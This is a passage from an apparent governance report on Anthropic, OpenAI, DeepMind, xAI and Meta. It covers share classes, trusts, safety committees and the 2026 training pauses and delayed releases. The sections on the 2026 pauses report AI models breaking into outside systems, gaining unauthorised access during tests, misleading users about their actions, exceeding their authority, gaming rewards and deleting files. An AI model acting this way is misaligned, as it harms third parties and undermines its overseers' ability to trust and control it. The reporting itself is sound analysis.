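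Neither the trust nor the founders can put their own candidate in the seventh seat. The trust has to find someone the committee will accept, and it cannot remove that director later for siding with management. Deadlock suits the founders better than the trust, because an empty seat usually leaves the chief executive in place. If the founders control the committee, it could keep the seat empty by refusing every nominee.

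The other founders may pose a more serious risk to Amodei. If four of them joined the trust against him, they could use the Class F share at the next election to replace all three directors the founders choose. The new board would have at least six votes to dismiss him. To prevent this, he needs the support of three of the other six founders.

Suppose that public shareholders want to replace Amodei, but the trust and the founders object. Shareholders don't vote on the chief executive, so they would first have to change the board. They have no vote on the trust's seats, and in the election for the other three, the founders would cast about 61% of the votes and everyone else at most 39%. The public shareholders would win no seats, so they could not count on any director's vote. Even if the trust later agreed with them, they would add nothing to the three votes it could count on.

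Public shareholders could still sell their shares and push the price down. They could also sue over how the directors balance the company's duties. Such a suit required $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

### Who can change or end the trust's powers

The Class T share does not expire, and the trustees cannot sell it. Public shareholders alone cannot end the trust's powers, because they are a minority in any general vote. The founders alone apparently cannot either. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. Delaware law also normally gives each class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that weaken its powers.

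The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz. Employees take part through the Class E shares, which let them vote on certain protections in the company's structure. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

The previous charter's thresholds in effect required the founders to win over investors to remove the trust's powers. The founders now seem to need employees' support instead. This change makes it much harder for investors who dislike a cautious trust to remove its powers, and may make it easier for the company's own leaders. How much easier depends on the majority required among employees.

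Delaware law normally gives the Class T holder a vote of its own, so the override probably works through an agreement that binds the trust, as loops concluded about the previous charter.

Anthropic's employees could protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders. Linking votes to charitable pledges gives more weight to employees who have committed to give away part of their wealth, and who may care more about the mission than the average employee. But they also have a reason to want a higher share price, because their pledged shares would then fund more charity. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023 when almost all of them sided with the chief executive against the board within days.

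The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so this route to an override would presumably close too, making the trust much more secure.

### Whether founders protect the mission better than markets

Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They know the technology far better than public shareholders or the current trustees, none of whom has made a career in AI safety. Olah, for example, leads research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

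In the prospectus, Anthropic points to decisions that cost it sales. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it chose not to develop image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. These choices show some willingness to give up revenue. But Anthropic made them before it had public shareholders, and leaving out image generation also let it concentrate on products that sold well.

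On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public shareholders cannot vote him out whether he keeps that promise or breaks it, so enforcement depends on the other founders, the trust's directors and the seventh director.

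Founder control gives Anthropic strong protection against a takeover, because nobody can buy a majority of the general votes without the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compares Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors had to choose between accepting Elon Musk's high offer and resisting him. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests too, but Anthropic's founders do not have to rely on that legal freedom.

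The arrangement also spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, which Musk alone controls. At least four of Anthropic's founders must agree to use the Class F share, so the others can outvote Amodei. How often they do so is not public.

Founder control has not obviously hurt investors at other companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on US technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on extra votes, which may explain much of the difference. Returns are also weak evidence of whether a company protected the public.

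Shareholders can push for safety as well as speed. The Straits Times notes that Meta, whose founder controls it, spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders could ignore a similar campaign just as easily.

### Managers who answer mainly to one another

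All seven members of the Founder LLC work at Anthropic. They include its chief executive, president, chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect. These managers elect three of the directors who supervise them and can probably block a fourth. If a dispute with the trust becomes serious enough, they can appeal to people who work for them. The structure therefore protects managers from the trust as well as from investors.

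The protection has limits. The founders cannot remove the trust's three directors, who can question executives, see board papers and make a disagreement public by resigning. If the seventh director is willing to oppose management, the trust has a majority. Much depends on the character of that director and of the trustees. Frazier calls choosing five trustees to make such important decisions "a gamble of sorts", and notes that the founders helped to select the first ones.

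The rule that bars trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic does not apply to the directors they choose. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A donor-advised fund he set up, which holds money for charity, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Neither makes him dependent on management, but a delayed release that lowered the share price would reduce the value of his shares and, if the fund bought, the money available for his charitable giving.

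Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the roughly $79 billion it expected from the offering, would cover about three years of payments at that rate, before any other costs or income. The listing has therefore given the founders more room to slow down in the near term, as Amodei argues, but over a longer period they still need fast growth or new investors to meet the commitments.

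Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the offering. Several of them supply chips or data centres on which Anthropic depends, which gives them influence beyond what their shares give them.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. She also worries that leaders who sincerely believe their work benefits humanity may not ask how to measure that benefit when they are surrounded by people who agree. Seven colleagues who have worked together for years face this risk, and public shareholders cannot vote to correct them. The trustees bring outside views, but Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, probably well after the company expects AI to transform the world.

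## Who decided the pauses, delays and policy changes of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back models and changed their rules on when to do either. Executives and staff appear to have made most of these decisions. In their main public accounts, the companies do not credit OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust with starting any of them.

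Most of the slowdowns followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI agent in training, which should have been offline, reached a public chatbot.

Each decision below either disadvantaged the company in some way or loosened a safeguard. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI placed at its highest risk level for hacking. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains Anthropic's rules on safeguards for increasingly capable models. A board can take part in a decision without public credit, so "none" in the last column means only that neither the companies nor the press reported a board role.

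| Decision | Cost or effect | Who answered for it publicly | Role credited to the board, committee or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | A looser safeguard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes | Board approves changes after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | A contract worth up to $200 million at risk | Dario Amodei | None |
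| Anthropic halts evaluations and some training, summer | Several weeks of higher-risk training | The company | None |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Sam Altman | None |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, September | Weeks of delay and limits on hacking features | Two safety managers | None |
| OpenAI stops work on its most capable models, September | Training, evaluation and tool use halted | The company | None |
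| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No October launch | Its head of safety systems | None |

### How OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level, which makes an existing danger significantly worse. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning it creates a new kind of danger, safeguards are required while the model is still being developed.

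The decision passes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model and write reports on its capabilities and the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, assesses the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
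4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. Where necessary, the board can reverse it or order a different course.

The chief executive also has a great deal of influence over the second stage. He or his delegate appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation, so that it cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same chain, so OpenAI's management can loosen the policy without a board vote, although the board could step in. The framework already allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and find that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

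Before September 2024, Altman was a member of the committee and it could only make recommendations, according to Fortune (2024). Under the settlement with California's attorney general, the committee can now halt a release itself. But in November 2026 Stokel-Walker still described the chief executive or his delegate as deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee examined a decision closely and accepted it or never discussed it.

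### OpenAI's training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman announced the news himself. The newsletter writer mtslive wrote in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused training on its own over safety. Its earlier delays, including seven months for GPT-4, had affected releases.

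OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. Some of the cost will continue, since monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. A company that spends $1 billion on that use would need about $200 million more to monitor it.

The framework might explain part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. However, OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the July break-in, in which Astra took no part. It also continued some work on Astra under tighter controls, which somebody had to judge adequate.

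OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements had taken effect, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The restart is a better test of oversight than the pause, because a commercial company always has a reason to resume, while even a board devoted to profit might want a pause after a public break-in. OpenAI did not name the people who confirmed that the requirements were met, and neither post mentioned the board or the committee. The committee can require changes to safety measures, but it is unclear whether this power includes a formal vote on restarting training.

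The September pause began with a much faster decision. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and staff stopped the run roughly two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that category, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

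Part-time directors cannot take part in decisions at that speed. They can approve the procedure beforehand and ask afterwards why a run continued for hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. A board would have had time to consider this second, wider decision, but Mint and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* attribute it only to OpenAI.

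### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it two days later. It went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

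Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, another safety manager, explained these measures to journalists. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the test its framework sets for a release. If OpenAI followed the framework, Altman or his delegate accepted the remaining risk.

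The committee could have stopped this release, and it had evidence for and against doing so. In an OpenAI test based on the July break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of cases. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. The two tests measured different things, and neither proves that OpenAI should have waited. Still, a committee would have had good reason to ask questions about a model with these abilities, and OpenAI wrote nothing about what it asked in its posts before the release.

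At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. In internal tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, and it sometimes exceeded its authority without checking with anyone. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off, because the newer model was also better at persisting with difficult tasks.

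The financial cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to improve it, so it mainly lost time rather than its investment. Mowshowitz wrote in the autumn that Anthropic clearly had the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next versions appeared. Not having the product may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue shortfall in November, but many other factors may have contributed too.

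Jain spoke for the decision but did not necessarily make it. The committee could have been involved, since its remit is broad enough to cover a model that misreports its own actions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it deals with the whole range of safety problems, as well as threats to humanity's existence. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the choice to OpenAI without naming a decision-maker.

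### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the Pentagon

The best-documented role for an insulated board in 2026 concerns the loosening of a safeguard. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge from earlier versions to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards.

Under version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board had to approve them in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, its directors approved the looser rule. The trustees had a right to be consulted but could not block the change. Trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until April, so they could not have outvoted the rest of the board in February.

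Version 2 of Anthropic's policy gave the board and trust less influence over individual models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with training or release, but had to share their decision and the evidence with the directors and trustees before acting on it. This gave directors a chance to object, but the policy did not give them a veto, which OpenAI's committee has. Changes to the policy itself need the board's approval at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

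Directors who cared about the mission could have approved the change in good faith if they feared that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, although the company will let outside evaluators work inside it. The objection to the change is that a pledge to pause is useful only when keeping it is inconvenient, and that was becoming more likely as models grew more capable. Without the pledge, a pause depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time.

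The same month, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors too. Amodei announced the refusal in a public statement under his own name that did not mention the board or the trust. A chief executive can evidently give up revenue on principle without directors forcing him to, at least when the founders agree with him. Amodei also proposes changes to the company's safety policy, so a great deal depends on his principles, both when the company keeps its limits and when it changes them.

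### Anthropic's halted evaluations and training

After the July disclosures, Anthropic stopped outside organizations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises) that it considered riskier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

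Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it barred changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, equal to about 3% of its workforce in September. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet set conditions before resuming its earlier work.

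Anthropic says its security team started the April security effort. An interruption on this scale would normally need the chief executive's agreement, and directors would probably hear of it, but Anthropic does not mention the board or the trust in its account.

The dates make it harder to credit these decisions to the trust's control of the board. The security effort began in early April, shortly before trust-appointed directors gained their majority on 14 April, and they had lost that majority by the time of the summer pauses. Those directors may have supported both decisions, but the company did not need a trust-appointed majority to make either costly choice.

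Directors also depended on what Anthropic's tests could detect. In a later post on the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe problems. Executives therefore had no warning to pass on to directors, who would have needed their own experts or a habit of questioning the tests.

### Why the companies slowed down

Managers' own judgement explains much of what happened. Anthropic took its spring measures months before the July disclosures, in response to problems its own staff had found. At OpenAI, Altman wrote as Astra's release approached that "caution is warranted" and that nobody fully understood the consequences of such capable AI, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. The lost training time and added computing costs make his statement more credible, though any executive would have good reason to write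 this after a break-in.

Customer demand is a simpler explanation for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses want AI agents to stay within their instructions and report truthfully. A model that does neither is a defective product as well as a safety risk, and an ordinary software company might delay it too. Customer demand explains the training pauses less well, because they delayed products without fixing anything that customers had complained about. It doesn't explain the limits on Astra's hacking abilities, which security firms would presumably have paid to use.

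Governments were involved in at least one of the releases. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its launch under a voluntary scheme that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes Altman as saying of the review, "we of course did it". He called the process productive but did not say that officials had demanded a change. OpenAI also faces binding rules. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, which both cover how it manages severe risks. These obligations give managers a reason to be careful whoever sits on the board, although none of the companies' accounts attributes a pause to a legal order.

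Publicity probably affected what the companies disclosed more than what they did. OpenAI revealed its pause on 18 August, and Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal one, about two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic also used its announcement to repeat its call for a slower pace across the industry. Announcing a pause that is largely over requires little sacrifice and can make a company look responsible. But Anthropic had started its most disruptive work in April, before any rival had announced a pause, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, where it would have liked to show a new model.

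The boards could have influenced these decisions without leaving a public trace. Directors would certainly have discussed the Hugging Face break-in. A chief executive who expects the committee to block a release may withdraw it first, so the committee can change the outcome without using its power. Kolter's testimony that the committee has formally requested two delays makes this more plausible. OpenAI's August and September posts do not connect either request with Astra.

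Both companies also had reasons to publicise any role their boards had played. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares while two attorneys general watched whether its foundation really supervised the business, so evidence that the committee had been firm would have helped the company. Yet when the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee in September, it said the committee was important but did not credit it with any of the recent pauses. This is only modest evidence that the committee was not decisive, because lawyers may have advised silence and directors may prefer to give advice in private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well such companies are governed when they are "not required to make very much public".

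Meta, which its founder controls, also delayed a model over safety concerns in 2026, so a developer doesn't need an insulated board to make this kind of decision. Such a board would matter most when directors object to a plan that executives support. The known record of these pauses contains no such disagreement.

Future disagreements are easy to imagine. Helen Toner, who helped remove Altman in 2023, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, adds that market pressure will affect how long such caution lasts. The committee relies on senior safety staff for its information, and several had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

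OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the 2025 version, the chief executive or his delegate would make the final decision on the new rules unless the board intervened.

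## Developers without an insulated board: Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

No non-profit or trust chooses the directors of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, while Elon Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. These companies are useful to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a practice that both groups adopt just as readily cannot simply be credited to an insulated board.

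### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory co-founded by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an article in the magazine *1843* that 9to5Google summarises. The agreement kept Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Much of this came from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. The board's membership was unknown, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it.

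As described, the board's control applied only to AGI, so the board could not have used it to delay an ordinary product. Someone would also have had to decide that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's old agreement with OpenAI, which excluded AGI from its licences, had the same weakness.

Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at SpaceX, heard the laboratory's plans, and then backed OpenAI as a rival. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account of Hassabis's anger at being double-crossed. People who know enough to oversee an AI laboratory may also want to compete with it, and a ban on owning its shares would not remove that conflict.

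DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure like those of non-profit groups. They feared that a single company would control the powerful AI they were researching, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google refused. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, according to Parmy Olson's *Wall Street Journal* story, cited in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

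Google had good commercial reasons to refuse DeepMind an independent board. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regarded AI as the key to the company's future, and Alphabet had invested billions of dollars in it. Google was also covering DeepMind's large losses, and might have kept paying for research that an independent board barred from Google's products. Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to shareholders how giving up control of such a valuable asset served their interests.

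Google could refuse DeepMind's request for a new structure because it owned the company. A parent that holds a subsidiary's shares elects its directors and can replace them, so DeepMind's managers needed Google's consent. They could threaten to resign, or claim that Google had broken the agreement made around the sale, but they had no vote. DeepMind was asking Google to give up control it had already bought, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set up the first versions of their structures before they raised most of their money, so investors had to accept the terms or stay out.

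*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Hassabis's proposals for regulating AI, claims that he sold DeepMind on condition that Google would not make a deal like its recent one with the US Department of War. That deal lets the department use Google's models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary also says that Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned, tried and failed to prevent it. Without the text of the 2014 sale terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise. Anthropic refused similar demands, but no public account attributes the refusal to its trust, so the difference may come from who runs each company.

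Hassabis's position gave DeepMind some informal protection. In August 2026 he stepped aside as its chief executive to concentrate on science (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for delivering the Gemini models, said that the mission to benefit humanity had not changed but that DeepMind must work with "absolute intention and velocity". Several engineers told Fortune they feared that DeepMind's long-standing separation from Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, the separation depended on one respected leader, and DeepMind has no shares or board seats of its own that it could use to restore it.

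### How xAI gained and lost a public mission

Musk's xAI dates from 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. It was formed as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and aimed to have a positive effect on society and the environment. On paper, Nevada's duties were stricter than Delaware's. The law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year and the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

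xAI's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) lasted little more than a year. xAI dropped it without publicity in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that were PBCs.

Apparently nobody outside the company had to agree. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, and California's attorney general receives notice before it does so. If a benefit corporation has no such separate guardian, its owners can drop the mission whenever they find it inconvenient.

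xAI then became part of a much larger company. It bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the companies as being under common control, so Musk was on both sides of each deal. The result has no trust or non-profit above it.

### SpaceX's control terms

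SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Class A shares sold to the public have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The share counts in *S-1/A#2*, a later version of SpaceX's prospectus, imply that he held about 82% of the votes afterwards, although he owned less than half of the shares.

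| Check on management | Usual position in a listed US company | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Shareholders have one vote per share | Class B holders alone elect 51% of the board, and both classes elect the rest |
| Removing the chief executive | The board decides | Only Class B holders can remove Musk |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the board | Only the audit committee must be fully independent |
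| Suing directors on the company's behalf | A small shareholder can bring a case | Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price |
| Proposing a shareholder vote | Small shareholders can qualify | Proposers need 3% of the voting shares for six months and must canvass holders of 67% of the votes |

The rule on removing Musk goes further than ordinary founder control. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, called it "not common" in comments to Reuters quoted by Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. At other companies the board can usually dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling founder keeps control by being able to replace the board. SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk even if they all turned against him. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), pension-fund overseers objected that, "as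 a mathematical matter", he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in February 2024. Whitehead links the move to a Delaware judge's decision, later overturned, to void Musk's Tesla pay package because the board was not independent enough. Texas lets a listed company set the 3% threshold for lawsuits, while in a listed Delaware PBC, $2 million of shares is enough to sue over how directors balance their duties. SpaceX's bylaws also send most disputes to a Texas business court, bar class actions and waive jury trials, though the company acknowledges that courts may not enforce some of these terms.

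Investors who dislike such terms can refuse to buy the shares, but this is harder for funds that follow an index. Whitehead notes that under Nasdaq's new rules, a large company can join the exchange's main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Index funds must then buy its shares almost immediately, which weakens the bargaining position of investors who might have demanded changes.

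Founder control can protect a purpose that impatient shareholders would reject. One billion of Musk's restricted shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Few investors seeking short-term returns would choose that target. But Musk's control doesn't commit the company to caution with AI. Shareholders cannot stop him from delaying a model or from releasing one too early.

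Musk's control of SpaceX also matters to Anthropic, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore withdraw computing power that Anthropic relies on, even if Anthropic's trust and directors objected. He has a strong reason to keep the contract, because ending it would lose SpaceX $15 billion a year, about 80% of its 2025 revenue.

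### Meta's founder and its open models

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He and a few early insiders hold most of the Class B shares, which have extra votes. For example, if 13 of a company's 100 shares have ten votes each and the rest have one, those 13 shares have 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. Meta's board could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect a new board.

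Zuckerberg's changing approach to Meta's most advanced models shows how much depends on him. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model's April launch as a test of his multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Meta at first withheld the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It cited safety concerns, but in August it promised to publish the weights of one version, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. That version, Muse Spark 1.2, was Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

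Publishing weights is harder to reverse than launching a product, because Meta cannot recall downloaded copies. Zuckerberg defends publishing them on safety grounds. He believes wide access prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, and that if one AI system can hack computers, everyone should have an AI system to defend theirs. In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised developers that train more advanced models without releasing them.

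Many people who worry about AI would draw the opposite conclusion. Directors with a public mission might also disagree, so a mission would not guarantee that Meta kept its weights private, but it might mean that more than one person had to be convinced. Meta has no trustees or foundation directors who can insist on that, and its other shareholders don't have enough votes to do so.

### The delay of Muse

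On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can use a web browser and connect to services such as email and shopping. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse is a product built on Meta's latest models, although some reports call Muse itself a model. A week later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security", in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026).

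Muse's design fits that explanation. A separate system, Sentinel, decides whether each action Muse suggests should go ahead, be blocked or go to the user for approval. Meta also had to avoid asking so often that users would approve everything without reading it. A careless agent could do damage, and Summer Yue, a Meta employee, had described how an agent running on the open-source project OpenClaw deleted files from her computer. Solving such problems could easily take months.

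The only direct evidence of why Meta waited comes from Zuckerberg. He was arguing at the time that developers did not need a coordinated slowdown, so he had an interest in presenting Meta as already careful. He also gave commercial reasons, writing that people won't use agents that ignore their wishes and that developers face large legal claims if their models cause harm. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* reports an interview in which he said that he had held Muse back to make it "a better product for people", and that this was right for Meta too.

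This makes the delay a more useful comparison, although it was less of a sacrifice. Meta has no mission board, and its founder still postponed an important product when he thought users' trust was at stake. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the same reason, so a delay alone does not show that a board caused it.

Estimating how mission boards affect risky launches requires knowing how often similar companies without such boards delay theirs, and nobody has a reliable count. Suppose, for example, that companies without mission boards delay 50 of every 100 risky launches, and that otherwise identical companies with such boards delay 60. Even if the boards caused the whole difference, they would account for only 10 of the 60 delays.

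Zuckerberg's reasons apply most when users notice the harm or victims can sue. They apply less to a disaster that mostly hurts non-customers, or one so large that the company could not pay for the damage. Even legal claims can take a long time to change a company's behaviour, as Meta's years of resistance over children's safety suggest. A mission board would have more to contribute in these cases than in the delay of a personal assistant.

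Another weakness of the comparison is that the companies faced different financial pressures. Google and Meta have large advertising profits that can cover the cost of a delay, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors. If the boards at OpenAI and Anthropic did encourage caution, the companies' need for money could have offset some of the effect, so similar behaviour at Meta would not prove that those boards made no difference.

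Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would devote a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to a race towards AI that improves itself. This commitment could slow a dangerous kind of research, if Meta keeps it. But Zuckerberg can change it as freely as he changed the policy on Muse Spark's weights, and shareholders who objected could not outvote him.

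## Foundations and trusts that own companies: Novo Nordisk and Hershey

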